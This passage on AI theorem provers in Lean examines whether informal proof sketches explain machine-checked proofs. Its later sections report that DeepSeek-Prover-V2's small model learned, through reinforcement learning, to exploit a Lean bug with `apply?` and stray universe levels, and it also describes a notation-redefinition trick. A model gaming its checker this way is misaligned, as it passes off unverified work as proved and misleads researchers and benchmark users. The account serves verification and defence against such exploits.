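A tactic can redo a calculation that the sketch got wrong. The model in *Lean-STaR* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2024) writes a short thought in English before each tactic. In one published example, a thought contains a calculation error, but the proof still checks because the next tactic, `nlinarith`, does the calculation itself. The paper presents this as a benefit of combining a language model with Lean.

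A smaller example shows how this works. Suppose a sketch says: "(x − 2)² = x² − 4x + 2, and a square is never negative, so x² + 2 ≥ 4x. Therefore x² + 4 ≥ 4x." The expansion should end in 4, not 2, and the claim x² + 2 ≥ 4x is false when x = 2. The prover then writes:

```lean
example (x : ℝ) : x ^ 2 + 4 ≥ 4 * x := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - 2)]
```

The code takes the square (x − 2)² from the sketch and leaves the expansion to `nlinarith`, which gets it right. The proof may well depend on the sketch here, since the choice of square is the main idea. (In the squares example discussed earlier, the proof avoided a wrong expansion by never expanding anything.)

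Lean-STaR's training also does nothing to discourage such errors. Lin and colleagues used expert iteration, so a thought with a wrong sum became a training example if the proof succeeded.

In *ProofGap*, standard Lean tactics proved 11.2% of the steps without a language model. At those steps, a sketch could contain almost anything and a valid proof would still be available.

The language model can also correct the mistake as it writes the Lean. In Gui and colleagues' experiment with edited proofs, the four specialised provers and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept a changed number or symbol in an average of only 6.3% of classifiable outputs and restored the original in the rest. ProofBridge and ProofFlow, which are designed to translate proofs, kept the change in 41.8% and 26.1%. In one case, ProofBridge wrote `4 = 2 ^ 2` even though Gui and colleagues had changed "Rewrite 4 as 2²" to "Rewrite 4 as 5²".

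These percentages show that mistakes in the English text are often absent from the Lean code. They don't measure how often a valid proof follows a wrong text, because Gui and colleagues also classified outputs that didn't compile.

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call this *silent correction* in *FaithformBench* and measure it differently. They alter correct reasoning steps to make them false, have a system state each altered step in Lean, and run a prover on the result. If the prover succeeds, the Lean statement can't mean the same thing as the false step. All four specialised translation systems had high rates of silent correction, and those that handled correct steps best were the most likely to do it. Four general-purpose models did it much less often.

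One of those four was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which restored the original in about 95% of Gui and colleagues' cases. The difference probably comes from the task. Cornish and colleagues asked only for a statement, which can compile even if it is false. Gui and colleagues asked for a whole proof that compiles, which is hard for a model to write if it copies a false step. A prover's task is closer to Gui and colleagues' task, so we should expect it to correct many of the slips in its sketch.

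The mistake may also be in a remark that the formal proof never uses. Suppose the task is to show that n² + n is even for every natural number n, and the sketch reads: "n² + n + 41 is always a prime larger than 2, so it is odd, and therefore n² + n is even." The formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 41². A Lean proof can avoid primes by factoring n² + n as n(n + 1) and treating even and odd n separately.

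How serious this error is depends on how the remark is used in the argument. If the sketch had argued that one of n and n + 1 must be even, and mentioned the primes only as an aside, most readers would forgive the error. DeepSeek's Olympiad sketch falls somewhere in between, because its argument uses the wrong value of −47 but the error does no harm. A strict grader would mark that sketch wrong and a lenient one might not, so any figure for "right sketches" depends partly on the grader.

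The prover can also change its approach. The flawed solution for x³ + y⁴ = 7, which used remainders on division by 7, led a prover to a failed proof. An agent could have read Lean's error message, switched to remainders on division by 13, and finished with a valid proof, but the sketch would still be wrong. Changes like this leave a larger mismatch between sketch and proof than a corrected sum does, because the reader of the sketch gets an argument that can't work at all.

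Finally, the hypotheses may contradict each other, in which case any conclusion follows. Here is a theorem with an impossible assumption:

```lean
example (x : ℕ) (h : 2 * x = 5) : x = 3 := by
  omega
```

A sketch of a proof that 2x = 5 implies x = 3 for a natural number x might round 2.5 up to 3. That step is invalid, but `omega` still proves the goal because no natural number satisfies 2x = 5, and a contradictory hypothesis implies any conclusion, including x = 7.

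Cornish and colleagues found a case like this in the output of Kimina's translation model. They took a step that assumed 3ˣ = 5 and made it false by changing a 45 in it to 51. (The original number would fit a conclusion such as 3ˣ⁺² = 9 · 5 = 45.) The model treated x as a real number when it translated the original step, but as a natural number when it translated the altered one. The powers of 3 go 1, 3, 9, so no natural number x satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and the false claim became provable because anything follows from an impossible assumption.

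Lean doesn't warn about impossible hypotheses because proofs routinely use them, for instance to dismiss a case that can't occur. Finding them in a theorem's statement takes a separate check. *Algebraic World Model* (2026), which describes proofs about the rules of games, includes a test with six theorems that hold only because their hypotheses are impossible or because no starting position satisfies them. An audit of the statements flagged all six, although theorems like these can compile in Lean.

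### Checking each step separately

Lean can find more of these mistakes if it checks the sketch's steps and not just the theorem. *FaithSieve* explains why checking the theorem isn't enough. If a written proof derives b from a, and then c from b, a formal proof that a implies c doesn't establish either step. For example, a sketch might derive x² > 10 from x > 3, and then x² > 8 from x² > 10. The conclusion follows from x > 3, since x² is then more than 9, and a good prover will show this immediately. But the first step is false, because x = 3.1 gives x² = 9.61.

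FaithSieve searches a written proof for the first wrong step. A language model, instructed not to repair anything, divides the proof into small steps and records the assumptions and the goal before and after each one. It then rates how suspicious each step looks. For the earliest suspicious step and a few before it, the system writes out what each would have to establish. If a step splits the proof into cases, this includes the claim that the cases cover every possibility.

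Next, the system states the claim in Lean and scores how well the Lean preserves its meaning:

score = √(premises × conclusion) × overall

Each of the three quantities is between 0 and 1. The first two measure how much of the step's assumptions and conclusion the Lean statement preserves, and the third accounts for faults such as a reversed implication. A Lean statement that scores 0.5 for its assumptions and is otherwise perfect gets an overall score of √0.5, or about 0.71. If the score is too low, the system revises the statement. Otherwise, a prover tries to prove the claim or, when the step looks wrong, to refute it. A timeout counts as inconclusive.

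The developers tested this on 350 proofs of olympiad-style problems. GPT-4o had written the proofs, and experts had marked the first wrong step in each, if there was one. These are the results with GPT-5.4 as the underlying model:

| Version | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Full system | 81.4% |
| Small steps reviewed in English only | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 judging the whole proof in one pass | 72.3% |
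| Full system with looser checks on meaning | 70.9% |
| Full system without the division into small steps | 60.9% |

A verdict is correct if the system accepts a valid proof or identifies the exact step where an invalid one first goes wrong. The last row shows that without the small steps, the system did worse than GPT-5.4 alone, even though it could use Lean. This fits the idea that a prover can prove a coarse claim and so hide the mistake inside it, though removing one part of a complicated system can also do damage in other ways.

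FaithSieve was designed to grade proofs, but one could also use it on an AI prover's sketch after Lean has accepted the formal proof. This would take much more work than checking the theorem, because each step needs its own statement and proof. The small provers in *ProofGap* proved at most 35% of the steps in eight attempts, so a weak prover would leave most steps undecided.

### How much a valid proof should raise confidence in its sketch

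Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer if we know three things: how often sketches are right, how often a right sketch leads to a valid proof, and how often a wrong one does. Suppose that 40% of a prover's sketches are right, and that proofs check 10% of the time after a right sketch and 2% of the time after a wrong one. In 1,000 attempts we would expect:

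| | Proof checks | Proof fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right sketch | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Wrong sketch | 12 | 588 | 600 |
| Total | 52 | 948 | 1,000 |

Of the 52 valid proofs, 40 follow a right sketch, which is 77%. In symbols:

P(right | valid) = (0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.02 × 0.60) = 0.040 / 0.052 ≈ 0.77

A valid proof raises confidence that the sketch is right from 40% to 77%, so nearly a quarter of valid proofs still follow a wrong sketch. A failed proof lowers that confidence only from 40% to 38%, because 360 of the 948 failures follow a right sketch.

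Only the ratio of the two success rates matters. Rates of 1% and 0.2% would also give 77%, because a right sketch would still be five times as likely as a wrong one to lead to a valid proof. If both rates were 10%, 40 of every 100 valid proofs would come from right sketches, so confidence would stay at 40%.

Repeated attempts make the ratio smaller. Suppose a system keeps one sketch and makes up to 64 attempts at the Lean proof, each with the same chance of success as before, 10% if the sketch is right and 2% if it is wrong. If the attempts are independent, a right sketch leads to a valid proof 99.9% of the time and a wrong one 73% of the time. A valid proof then raises confidence that the sketch is right only from 40% to 48%.

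As a prover gets better at recovering from mistakes, a valid proof becomes weaker evidence that its sketch was right. In the extreme case, a system proves every problem whether its sketch is right or wrong, so its valid proofs are no evidence about its sketches. This applies to the four systems that proved every problem in ProofBench, at least on that benchmark's problems. Their sketches may be excellent, but we would have to read them to find out.

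The ratio can also be high for a prover that ignores its sketches. Suppose half of 1,000 attempts are on easy problems, where 80% of sketches are right and 20% of proofs are valid regardless of the sketch. The other half are on hard problems, where 20% of sketches are right and 1% of proofs are valid. We would expect 105 valid proofs, 81 of them after a right sketch. That is again 77%, compared with 50% of all attempts, but only because right sketches and valid proofs are both more common on easy problems. Someone who already knew whether a problem was easy or hard would learn nothing more about the sketch from whether the proof was valid.

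Checking the steps separately does much better, because a wrong sketch should rarely pass. Guo and colleagues had experts grade 137 whole proofs from their LeanSide studies, and the experts found 56 fully correct (41%, close to the 40% above), 57 with at least one wrong step, and 24 incomplete. LeanSide passed 41 of the 56 correct proofs and very few of the others. If it passed just one of the others, 98% of the proofs it passed (41 of 42) were correct. It also faulted 15 correct proofs. Students wrote these proofs, so the figures may differ for AI sketches.

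### Which of these numbers anyone has measured

FATE gives the share of right sketches, but only for four models on one subject. Its results also imply that a right sketch led to a valid proof at most three times in 39 (8%) for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and never for R1. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often a valid proof followed a wrong sketch, and with so few valid proofs the figure would have meant little.

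No published study seems to have graded the sketches of a set of verified proofs, which would show, without Bayes' rule, how often a verified proof follows a wrong sketch. MAGENTA comes closest, because it keeps the English solution that goes with each verified proof. Leang and colleagues tested it on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, an American competition with numerical answers. When they switched off the check that the Lean theorem matches the problem, the system returned 11 verified proofs. Five had a wrong answer, so at least five of the 11 English solutions were wrong. With the check on, the system returned 19 verified proofs and no wrong answers.

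Those five errors got through because the system had written the wrong theorem. That can't happen on a benchmark where people write the theorem and the prover can't change it. A correct answer also doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. On the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, MAGENTA produced verified proofs for all six problems, but Leang and colleagues observed a gap between the English explanations and the formal proofs. They added a final judge that rejects an explanation that doesn't support the same conclusion as the formal proof. They don't say how often it rejected one.

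The missing study, of how often verified proofs have correct sketches, is now feasible. FATE's experts graded 800 sketches, one from each of four models for each of 200 problems, but hardly any valid proofs existed to go with them. A prover that solves 80 of the FATE-H problems would supply 80 sketches of verified proofs, enough to estimate what share are correct to within about ten percentage points. The graders shouldn't know which proofs were verified, since that might make them lenient. Mixing in sketches from failed attempts would keep them from knowing, and would also provide the two success rates that the calculation needs.

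## When a sketch explains a formal proof

An expert can grade a sketch without opening the Lean file, so a perfect grade doesn't show that the sketch explains the proof Lean checked. Whether it does depends on what it means to explain a proof. Philosophers of mathematics have long argued about how written proofs relate to formal ones and what it takes to understand a proof. They mostly had human authors in mind, but many of their arguments apply equally to a sketch and a Lean file.

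### What a written proof has to do with a formal one

Mathematicians agree quickly about whether a proof is correct, although few of the proofs they write are detailed enough for a machine to check. In 2004 the philosopher Jody Azzouni argued that they agree because a written proof *indicates* a derivation, philosophers' word for a formal proof, and a derivation leaves no room for disagreement. In his view, mathematicians don't need to be able to write the derivation, or even know that they are relying on one. In *Does Reason Evolve?*, he compares written proofs to everyday speech, which consists largely of fragments that someone with the right training could turn into grammatical sentences.

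In *Interpreting Naproche*, Carl and Koepke offer their computer program Naproche as support for this view. It automatically turns simple proofs in ordinary language into derivations. While building it, they found many ways that parts of a text indicate parts of a derivation.

Yehuda Rav thought that mathematicians value a proof largely for its methods, which they can use on other problems, and that a formal derivation of the same theorem may not preserve those methods. He also thought that a written proof relies on the meanings of its terms, and that nobody can recover those meanings from formal symbols alone.

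Azzouni replies that formulas have meanings too, since a formula of arithmetic is about numbers just as an English sentence about them is. This seems right for Lean source code, where a line such as `n ^ 2 = 4 * (k ^ 2 + k) + 1` means as much to a reader as the same claim in a sketch. Rav's point about methods is harder to answer, because a call to `omega` can settle a goal without giving the reader anything to use elsewhere. Azzouni himself observes that a reader can confirm every step of a long derivation without seeing how the steps fit together.

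### One written proof, many formal ones

Tanswell (2015), in *A problem with the dependence of informal proofs on formal proofs*, raised a different difficulty for Azzouni and anyone else who thinks that written proofs owe their correctness to formal ones. In outline, the argument is:

1. On such a view, a written proof is correct and rigorous because of the formal proof, or proofs, that it corresponds to.
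2. A written proof usually corresponds to several formal proofs, which differ in more than notation.
3. The view therefore has to say which of them count. Otherwise a written proof could correspond to one correct formal proof and one incorrect one, and nothing would settle whether it was correct.
4. No principled rule picks out the ones that count.
5. So formal proofs can't explain why written proofs are correct, or why mathematicians agree about them.

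One of Tanswell's examples is a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. 31 dominoes, each the size of two adjacent squares, can't cover the remaining 62 squares. The missing corners have the same colour, so the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other left, while every domino covers one of each.

People have formalised this short argument in different ways. One version treats squares as pairs of coordinates and a covering as a set of pairs of adjacent squares. Another builds coverings one domino at a time and proves facts about them by induction. A third describes states of the board and the action of placing a domino, and uses finite-state machines.

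If we count only the formal proofs that properly capture the written one, someone has to judge which ones do, which requires already understanding the written proof. It is then hard to see how the written proof's correctness could depend on the formal ones.

Azzouni replies in *Does Reason Evolve?* that the variety of possible formalisations comes from insisting on formal *languages*. A formal language has no built-in chessboard, so formalising the argument means describing squares and adjacency with definitions and axioms, which can be done in many ways. In principle, though, a machine could check the colouring argument on the picture itself. If procedures that work on diagrams count as derivations, the written proof is already close to a derivation, and there are few choices left to make in formalising it.

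This is a good answer for the chessboard. Azzouni admits that it doesn't cover proofs in a field such as functional analysis, which borrow methods from all over mathematics and don't seem to belong to any single system of rules. The answer also doesn't help with an ordinary Lean proof, where a person or a prover still has to choose how to describe the board.

In *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, Hamami (2019) reconstructs and defends a related position, that a proof is rigorous if a routine procedure could translate it into a formal one. "Routine" here means mechanical, not easy. The procedure fills the gaps in the text, replaces each familiar inference with more basic rules, and then rewrites everything in formal symbols.

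Brendan Larvor objected that an argument is no longer the same piece of reasoning after such a translation. Hamami answers that it doesn't need to be the same reasoning, because the translation is more like compiling a computer program than translating a sentence into another language. This also suggests an answer to Tanswell, which is that the relevant formal proof is the one the procedure produces. But one could still ask why that procedure is the right one.

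Others accept the criticism. Tatton-Brown, in *Rigour and proof*, considers Tanswell's objections apparently valid and offers a different explanation of why mathematicians agree.

Tanswell's argument is strongest against the claim that a written proof's correctness depends on formal proofs, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that a skilled person can formalise any correct proof by making some choices along the way.

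One sketch can explain several formal proofs. The colouring argument explains both the coordinate version and the inductive version if each comes down to counting squares of each colour. But as Hamami's comparison with compiling suggests, a formal proof can confirm that a theorem is true without preserving the reasoning in the sketch, so someone has to look at both to find out whether a sketch explains a particular formal proof.

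### What it takes to understand a proof

In 1978 Mark Steiner proposed that an explanatory proof relies on a *characterizing property*, one that distinguishes something in the theorem from similar things. The proof has to make clear that the result depends on this property, and changing the property should lead to related theorems with related proofs.

The irrationality of √2 is a good example. If √2 were a fraction a/b, then a² would equal 2b². Every prime occurs an even number of times in the factorisation of a square, so 2 occurs an even number of times in a² but an odd number of times in 2b², which is impossible. The argument still works if we replace 2 with 3, but it fails for 4 because 4 contains the prime 2 twice. It should fail there, since √4 is a whole number.

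Critics have objected that some proofs seem explanatory but don't fit Steiner's account. For a reader of Lean proofs, the bigger limitation is that Steiner was mainly interested in why a *theorem* is true. Hamami quotes a textbook proof of the same theorem with a different argument. It assumes that a and b have no common factor, shows that a is even, writes a = 2c, and concludes that b is even too, contradicting the assumption. Someone who knows only the argument from prime factors understands why √2 is irrational, but might not see why the textbook proof needs to assume that a and b have no common factor.

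Hamami and Morris (2019), in *Plans and Planning in Mathematical Proofs*, point out that a proof usually results from careful planning, so it follows a plan made by the person who produced it. In *Understanding in Mathematics* (2023), they argue that understanding the proof itself means rationally reconstructing that plan. Roughly, the reader works out what each part of the proof is for and why it makes sense to proceed that way.

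This fits a reader's experience well, but an AI prover's formal proof may not have a single plan behind it. In DeepSeek's training examples, one model planned the lemmas and another proved them without seeing the plan. When `linarith` finds an argument, the model that called it may have had no plan for that step. A reader can work out a plan that makes sense of the Lean code, but it may not match the plan in the sketch.

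A plan can also be useful for more than one proof. In *Proof Planning*, Bundy uses "proof plan" to mean a pattern shared by a family of similar proofs, which a program can use to guide its search for new ones. Understanding such a plan includes knowing what else it might help prove.

Jeremy Avigad (2008) treats understanding a proof as a set of abilities, such as filling in missing details, pointing out where the proof uses a hypothesis, or adapting it to another problem. This makes understanding easier to test, because researchers can give people tasks instead of asking whether they feel they understand.

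The topologist William Thurston argued in 1994 that the aim of mathematics is to advance human understanding, not just to accumulate proved theorems. He thought the controversy over the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem arose because people wanted a proof they could understand, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

### Conditions for an explanation

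These accounts suggest a workable test. A sketch explains a formal proof if it

- names the steps that carry the formal proof's argument,
- makes clear which of these steps depend on which, and
- lets a reader rebuild the proof or adapt it.

The sketch doesn't need to include every step. According to Hamami's account of gaps in written proofs, an author may leave out a step if readers can fill it in from common background knowledge in a reasonable amount of time. For example, the textbook proof goes straight from "a² is even" to "a is even", which most readers can justify for themselves. We can say that a step carries the argument if the intended reader couldn't easily restore it.

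Whether a sketch explains a formal proof depends on the reader. Hamami describes how mathematicians learn to treat a familiar group of steps as one, and experienced Lean users do something similar with tactics. For them, "the rest is linear arithmetic" may explain a call to `linarith`, but a beginner may need to see which inequalities to add together.

*Proofs and the tools they use* (Macbeth, 2025) shows how short a good explanation can be. Macbeth took AI-written Lean proofs from recent papers, cleaned them up by hand, and summarised several of them in a sentence or two. One theorem, a variation on a 1962 Olympiad problem, is that if √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) > 1/2, then x is at least −1 and less than 1 − √31/8. Macbeth's summary gives only the key intermediate claim, √(x + 1) < 7/4 − 2x, which follows from moving √(x + 1) to the other side and squaring. Squaring again removes the remaining root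 and leaves a quadratic inequality, so a reader who knows the key claim can work out the rest.

To explain a proof, a sketch needs to show how the key claims depend on each other, which ProofFlow records in a graph. In the textbook proof that √2 is irrational, the conclusion that b is even follows from a² = 2b² and a = 2c. The assumption that a and b have no common factor is needed only at the end, for the contradiction. A reader who thought it was needed earlier would know the key claims but misunderstand how they fit together.

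Farooqui's theorem about increasing functions is a good test of whether a reader can adapt a proof. The written solution also proves the converse, that f(a) + f(b) ≥ f(−a) + f(−b) implies a + b ≥ 0, and the test is whether the reader can extend the Lean proof in the same way.

Deriving a + b ≥ 0 from the inequality for f would require a stronger hypothesis. The Lean theorem assumes only that f never decreases, so f could be constant, and the inequality would then hold for all a and b, including those with a + b < 0. The written solution avoids this problem by taking "increasing" to mean *strictly* increasing. Someone who understood how the four lines of Lean use the hypothesis should be able to see that it is too weak, which someone who had only memorised them might miss.

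Researchers could test readers in a similar way. They could delete an intermediate claim from a Lean proof and ask readers to restore it, or weaken a hypothesis and ask which line will fail. Along with the Lean proof, some readers would get the prover's sketch, some would get a sketch of a different proof, and the rest would get no sketch. If the prover's sketch explains the proof, readers who have it should do best.

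A sketch can pass this test without explaining how anyone discovered the proof. Macbeth's example is a 1983 Olympiad inequality about the sides a, b and c of a triangle:

a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0

Her summary says that the following expression is clearly nonnegative, and tells the reader to expand it and halve the result:

(a + b − c)(c + a − b)(c − a)² + (b + c − a)(a + b − c)(a − b)² + (c + a − b)(b + c − a)(b − c)²

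Each term is nonnegative because any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third. The expression is twice the left-hand side of the inequality, so the proof is complete, and any reader can rebuild it. Most readers will still reasonably wonder where the expression came from, but the answer would explain how the proof was discovered rather than why it works.

### A proof that checks every case

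In some formal proofs, most of the work consists of checking cases. Macbeth gives an example from the 1987 AIME. The problem is to find 3x²y² when x and y are integers with y² + 3x²y² = 30x² + 517. The answer is 588. In her summary, she writes that the equation implies y² ≤ 517, so y is between −22 and 22, and then adds, "Now case-bash."

The sketch explains the proof well. The key step is the bound on y, because it shows that checking 45 values is enough. A reader could easily adapt the proof, for example by working out the new range of y if 517 were replaced with 1,000.

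The summary doesn't explain why the answer is 588. Rewriting the equation as (3x² + 1)(y² − 10) = 507 helps explain it. Since 507 = 3 · 13² and 3x² + 1 is never divisible by 3, the first factor must be 1, 13 or 169. Only 13 works, and it gives x² = 4 and y² = 49, so 3x²y² = 588.

If a prover had written this factorisation as its sketch and then checked 45 cases in Lean, the sketch would explain the answer but not the formal proof. The summary that ends in "case-bash" is less satisfying but describes the formal proof more accurately. A reader who dislikes it is objecting to the proof rather than the summary, as many mathematicians objected to the proof of the four-colour theorem.

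A sketch of such a proof still has to explain why the cases cover every possibility. This takes one line in the AIME problem, but it can be the hardest part of a longer proof. "Lean checked all the cases" explains very little if the reader can't see where the list of cases came from.

### Ten pages of small steps

The Lean proof that Ren and colleagues print for the 1992 Olympiad problem runs from page 23 to 32 of their report. Lean users noticed its length the day they started discussing the model. One, Floris van Doorn, joked that the model had certainly learned to break proofs into small steps, and quoted a passage as an example. In 12 consecutive claims, the passage states three times that p = 2, q ≥ 3 and r ≥ 4, proving each one again with `omega`. It also states the same equation twice, with a call to `linarith` each time.

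An English sentence for each of these lines would be accurate but useless, because the repeated claims add nothing to the argument. It makes more sense to remove them before deciding what the sketch needs to cover. Macbeth found much of another AI-written proof irrelevant, and thought the model had failed to account for how much `linarith` and `simp` could do by themselves. A short argument can therefore have a long formal proof because the model used its tools badly.

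In this branch of DeepSeek's proof, p = 2 and the quotient is 2, so the equation becomes

2qr − 1 = 2(q − 1)(r − 1).

The sentence "The left side is odd and the right side is even, so this can't happen" explains why the branch is impossible. It explains the Lean code only if the code also uses parity. If the code instead bounds q and r and tries the remaining values, the sentence explains why the claim is true but not how Lean proves it. So the difference between explaining a theorem and explaining its proof also applies to each lemma inside a long proof.

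Despite the repetition, the model's own sketch explains the main argument of the proof, though not every local step. The complete Lean proof splits into the same three cases, so a reader can use the sketch to find the main parts of its ten pages and see why they are there. The sketch is much less useful for repairing a particular line, since it doesn't cover the code at that level of detail.

Van Doorn then praised the proofs. Some earlier models, he wrote, seemed to have learned only how to give `nlinarith` two useful arguments. The earlier models' proofs were much shorter but gave readers fewer intermediate claims to compare with a sketch. A proof's length alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a sketch can explain it.

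### A correct sketch of a different argument

It isn't always clear whether two texts give the same argument. *This proof which is not one* (2025) describes a disagreement about ancient Greek geometric proofs that later authors rewrote in algebra. Mathematicians tend to see the two versions as essentially the same, while historians tend to see them as essentially different. Both views can be reasonable, because historians want to know how the original author thought, while mathematicians may care only about the theorem and the main idea.

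When someone reads a sketch to understand a Lean file, we can ask whether the sketch leads them to expect the right things of the file. Suppose a prover writes the colouring argument for the chessboard, then gives a Lean proof in which a square is black when its coordinates add up to an even number. The sketch doesn't mention coordinates, but a reader will correctly expect the Lean proof to count 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

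Now suppose the Lean proof is a row-by-row search for a covering in which every attempt fails. The colouring sketch is still correct, and it explains the *theorem* better than any description of the search could. But the Lean proof doesn't use colours, so the sketch doesn't name any of the steps the proof depends on.

The difference matters if the reader tries to adapt the proof to a 100 × 100 board. The colouring argument still works, with 5,000 squares of one colour and 4,998 of the other. The search, however, has to keep track of which squares in the next row are already covered by dominoes from the row above. On an ordinary chessboard there are at most 2⁸ = 256 patterns of covered squares, but on the larger board there could be up to 2¹⁰⁰, far too many to check. A reader who relied on the sketch would wrongly expect the Lean proof to extend easily to the larger board.

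## The argument that a checked proof makes the sketch irrelevant

Someone who only wants to know whether 31 dominoes can cover the cut chessboard may not care that the colouring sketch and the row-by-row search are different arguments. If Lean has accepted the search, the dominoes don't fit. The same reasoning seems to cover every mismatch between a sketch and a checked proof:

1. The kernel's verdict depends only on the proof. It makes no difference who or what wrote the proof, or what text came before it.
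2. The formal theorem is the one that people meant to prove.
3. All anyone wants from a prover is to know that the theorem is true.
4. So once the kernel has accepted a proof, a mismatch between the sketch and the proof doesn't matter.

The conclusion follows from the premises, however bad the sketch is. Even if the sketch contained false steps or described a different proof, the reader in premise 3 would lose nothing.

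The first two premises are about Lean and can be tested. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, a guide for people who receive proofs from others, also treats them as separate questions: whether a theorem has a valid proof, and what its statement means. Premise 3 is about what readers want, and someone who reads a sketch to learn a method wants more than that premise allows.

### A new skill that turned out to be a bug

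DeepSeek-Prover-V2 came out on April 30, 2025. Its paper reported that the small version of the model had unexpectedly solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the large one had not, which raised the combined total from 49 to 62. It solved them in the mode that writes Lean without a sketch. Ren and colleagues noticed that the small model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, which was absent from the large model's proofs. They described this as a skill the model had discovered through reinforcement learning, and printed two of the proofs.

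`Cardinal.toNat` converts a cardinal number, which measures the size of a possibly infinite set, into a natural number. Converting 5 to a cardinal and back gives 5, so it would be odd if this step were the key to a hard problem.

The next day Wang Jingting, a user of the Lean community's forum, pointed out that both printed proofs relied on a tactic called `apply?` and otherwise proved almost nothing. Jason Rute, an AI researcher, added that the proof he looked at didn't use most of the theorem's assumptions. Other users ran the two proofs and found them incomplete.

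`apply?` is a search tool for people. It looks through the library for theorems that might help with the current goal and prints suggestions. If none of them finishes the goal, `apply?` fills the gap with `sorry` so that the person can keep working, and Lean normally warns that the theorem uses `sorry`. DeepSeek used Lean 4.9.0, in which that warning could disappear. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, reduced the problem to three lines:

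```lean
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?
```

`False` is a proposition with no proof, so this should fail. Lean 4.9.0 printed no error and no warning.

The second line matters because Lean sorts types into levels, called universes, to avoid paradoxes like the set of all sets. `Type _` refers to a level without specifying it, and Lean rejects a proof that introduces a level that isn't in the theorem's statement. Lean should have reported that error here.

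Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, worked out why Lean showed neither an error nor a warning. When Lean reports an error in a proof, it fills the broken spot with a special kind of `sorry` and hides later errors that involve that spot, so that one mistake doesn't produce many messages. `apply?` inserted the special `sorry` without first reporting an error. Lean then detected the stray universe level and stopped processing the theorem, but it hid the error because the message contained the special `sorry`. Lean never reached the later stage that usually warns about `sorry`.

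So Lean never added the theorem to its list of proved results, and the kernel never accepted it. If the next line of the file used `f`, Lean reported that `f` did not exist. Morrison therefore called this a bug in the user interface rather than a *soundness bug*, which would mean that the kernel had accepted a proof of something false.

The bug affected DeepSeek because its pipeline apparently took the absence of error messages from Lean to mean that a proof was correct. Huajian Xin, a co-author of the paper who had since left the company, said that the previous version of the prover judged proofs by Lean's messages and that the new one should work the same way. If so, the prover was rewarded for any file that produced no error messages, whether or not Lean had verified the proof.

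Zhu first thought the model had run into the bug by coincidence. He changed his mind after finding that `Cardinal.toNat` leaves a universe level open just as `Type _` does, since there was no mathematical reason to use cardinals. The model had probably tried the combination by chance during training and been rewarded for it. Training rewarded these outputs as correct proofs and so made them more common, which doesn't require any intention to cheat.

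George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, then checked the large model's 49 proofs with a stricter tool, and all of them passed. He lowered the score to 47 because two of the formal statements were much easier than the original problems. Ren and colleagues acknowledged in their revised paper that the small model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems.

### Which checks would have caught it

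Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, went through the checks that were available at the time. Together with the tests that other users ran, his list gives these results for Lean 4.9.0:

| Check | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `lake build` | Compiles the file and shows errors and warnings | Missed the gap |
| `#print axioms` | Lists the assumptions that a theorem rests on | Caught it, because the theorem didn't exist |
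| lean4checker | Runs the kernel again on the compiled theorems | Missed it, because it had no theorem to check |
| Autograder or SafeVerify | Compares the result with a separate copy of the statement | Caught it, because the theorem was missing |

`#print axioms` caught the gap, but not in the usual way, which is to list `sorryAx`, the sign of a leftover `sorry`. Lean 4.19.0, new in May 2025, had the opposite problem. For a theorem with a `sorry` and a stray universe level, compiling the file produced an error, but `#print axioms` could report that the theorem rested on no axioms. Each check failed in one of the two versions, but running both would have caught the gap in either.

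The bug that DeepSeek's model used had already disappeared in Lean 4.13.0. Zhu found a related case that still worked in the current version, and Lean's developers fixed it within days.

The Lean Language Reference now recommends four levels of checking, depending on how much the reader trusts the author. The first, for everyday work, is to look for a blue double tick beside the theorem in the editor, which means the kernel has accepted it. The second is to run `#print axioms` and confirm that it lists only Lean's three standard axioms. The third is to run lean4checker, which protects against code that adds theorems without the kernel checking them.

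The last level is a tool called comparator. The reader states the theorem in a trusted file, and comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, where it can't tamper with the rest of the computer. It then runs the kernel on the exported proof outside the sandbox and checks that it proves the theorem stated in the trusted file. Comparator would have rejected the `apply?` proofs, because they produced no theorem to compare.

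The comparison also protects against a subtler trick. David Xu, another forum user, wrote a file that redefines the notation `Real.sqrt` so that it returns its input unchanged, then proves `2 = Real.sqrt 2` in one step. The kernel correctly accepts this proof, because under the new notation the theorem only means that 2 equals 2. SafeVerify rejected the file because its theorem didn't match the one in the trusted copy.

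According to the guide, an honest author may make mistakes, while a malicious one tries to mislead the reader or exploit a bug. The guide classifies AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious, which makes sense for a model rewarded in training for getting past a particular checker. A human author would have little reason to mention a universe level just before a failed search, but a model may try it thousands of times and keep whatever the checker accepts.

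Premise 1 is therefore true of the kernel, but a proof's origin affects how carefully someone should confirm that the kernel checked it. The guide reserves comparator for high-risk cases such as prize competitions. Training a prover and publishing its benchmark scores seem high-risk too, because the prover can earn rewards repeatedly from an undetected gap.

### An audit of the published proofs

Forum users also searched the 439 miniF2F proofs that DeepSeek had released and found `apply?` in one of them. The theorem is that if n nonnegative numbers have product 1, their sum is at least n. The proof starts by stating the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which is the right idea. But the Lean version writes the exponent as `1 / m`, where m is a natural number, and Lean rounds such divisions down. For m = 2 the exponent is 0 instead of 1/2. For two zeros the claim then becomes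 0 ≥ 1, because Lean takes 0⁰ to be 1, so the claim is false and `apply?` could not have proved it.

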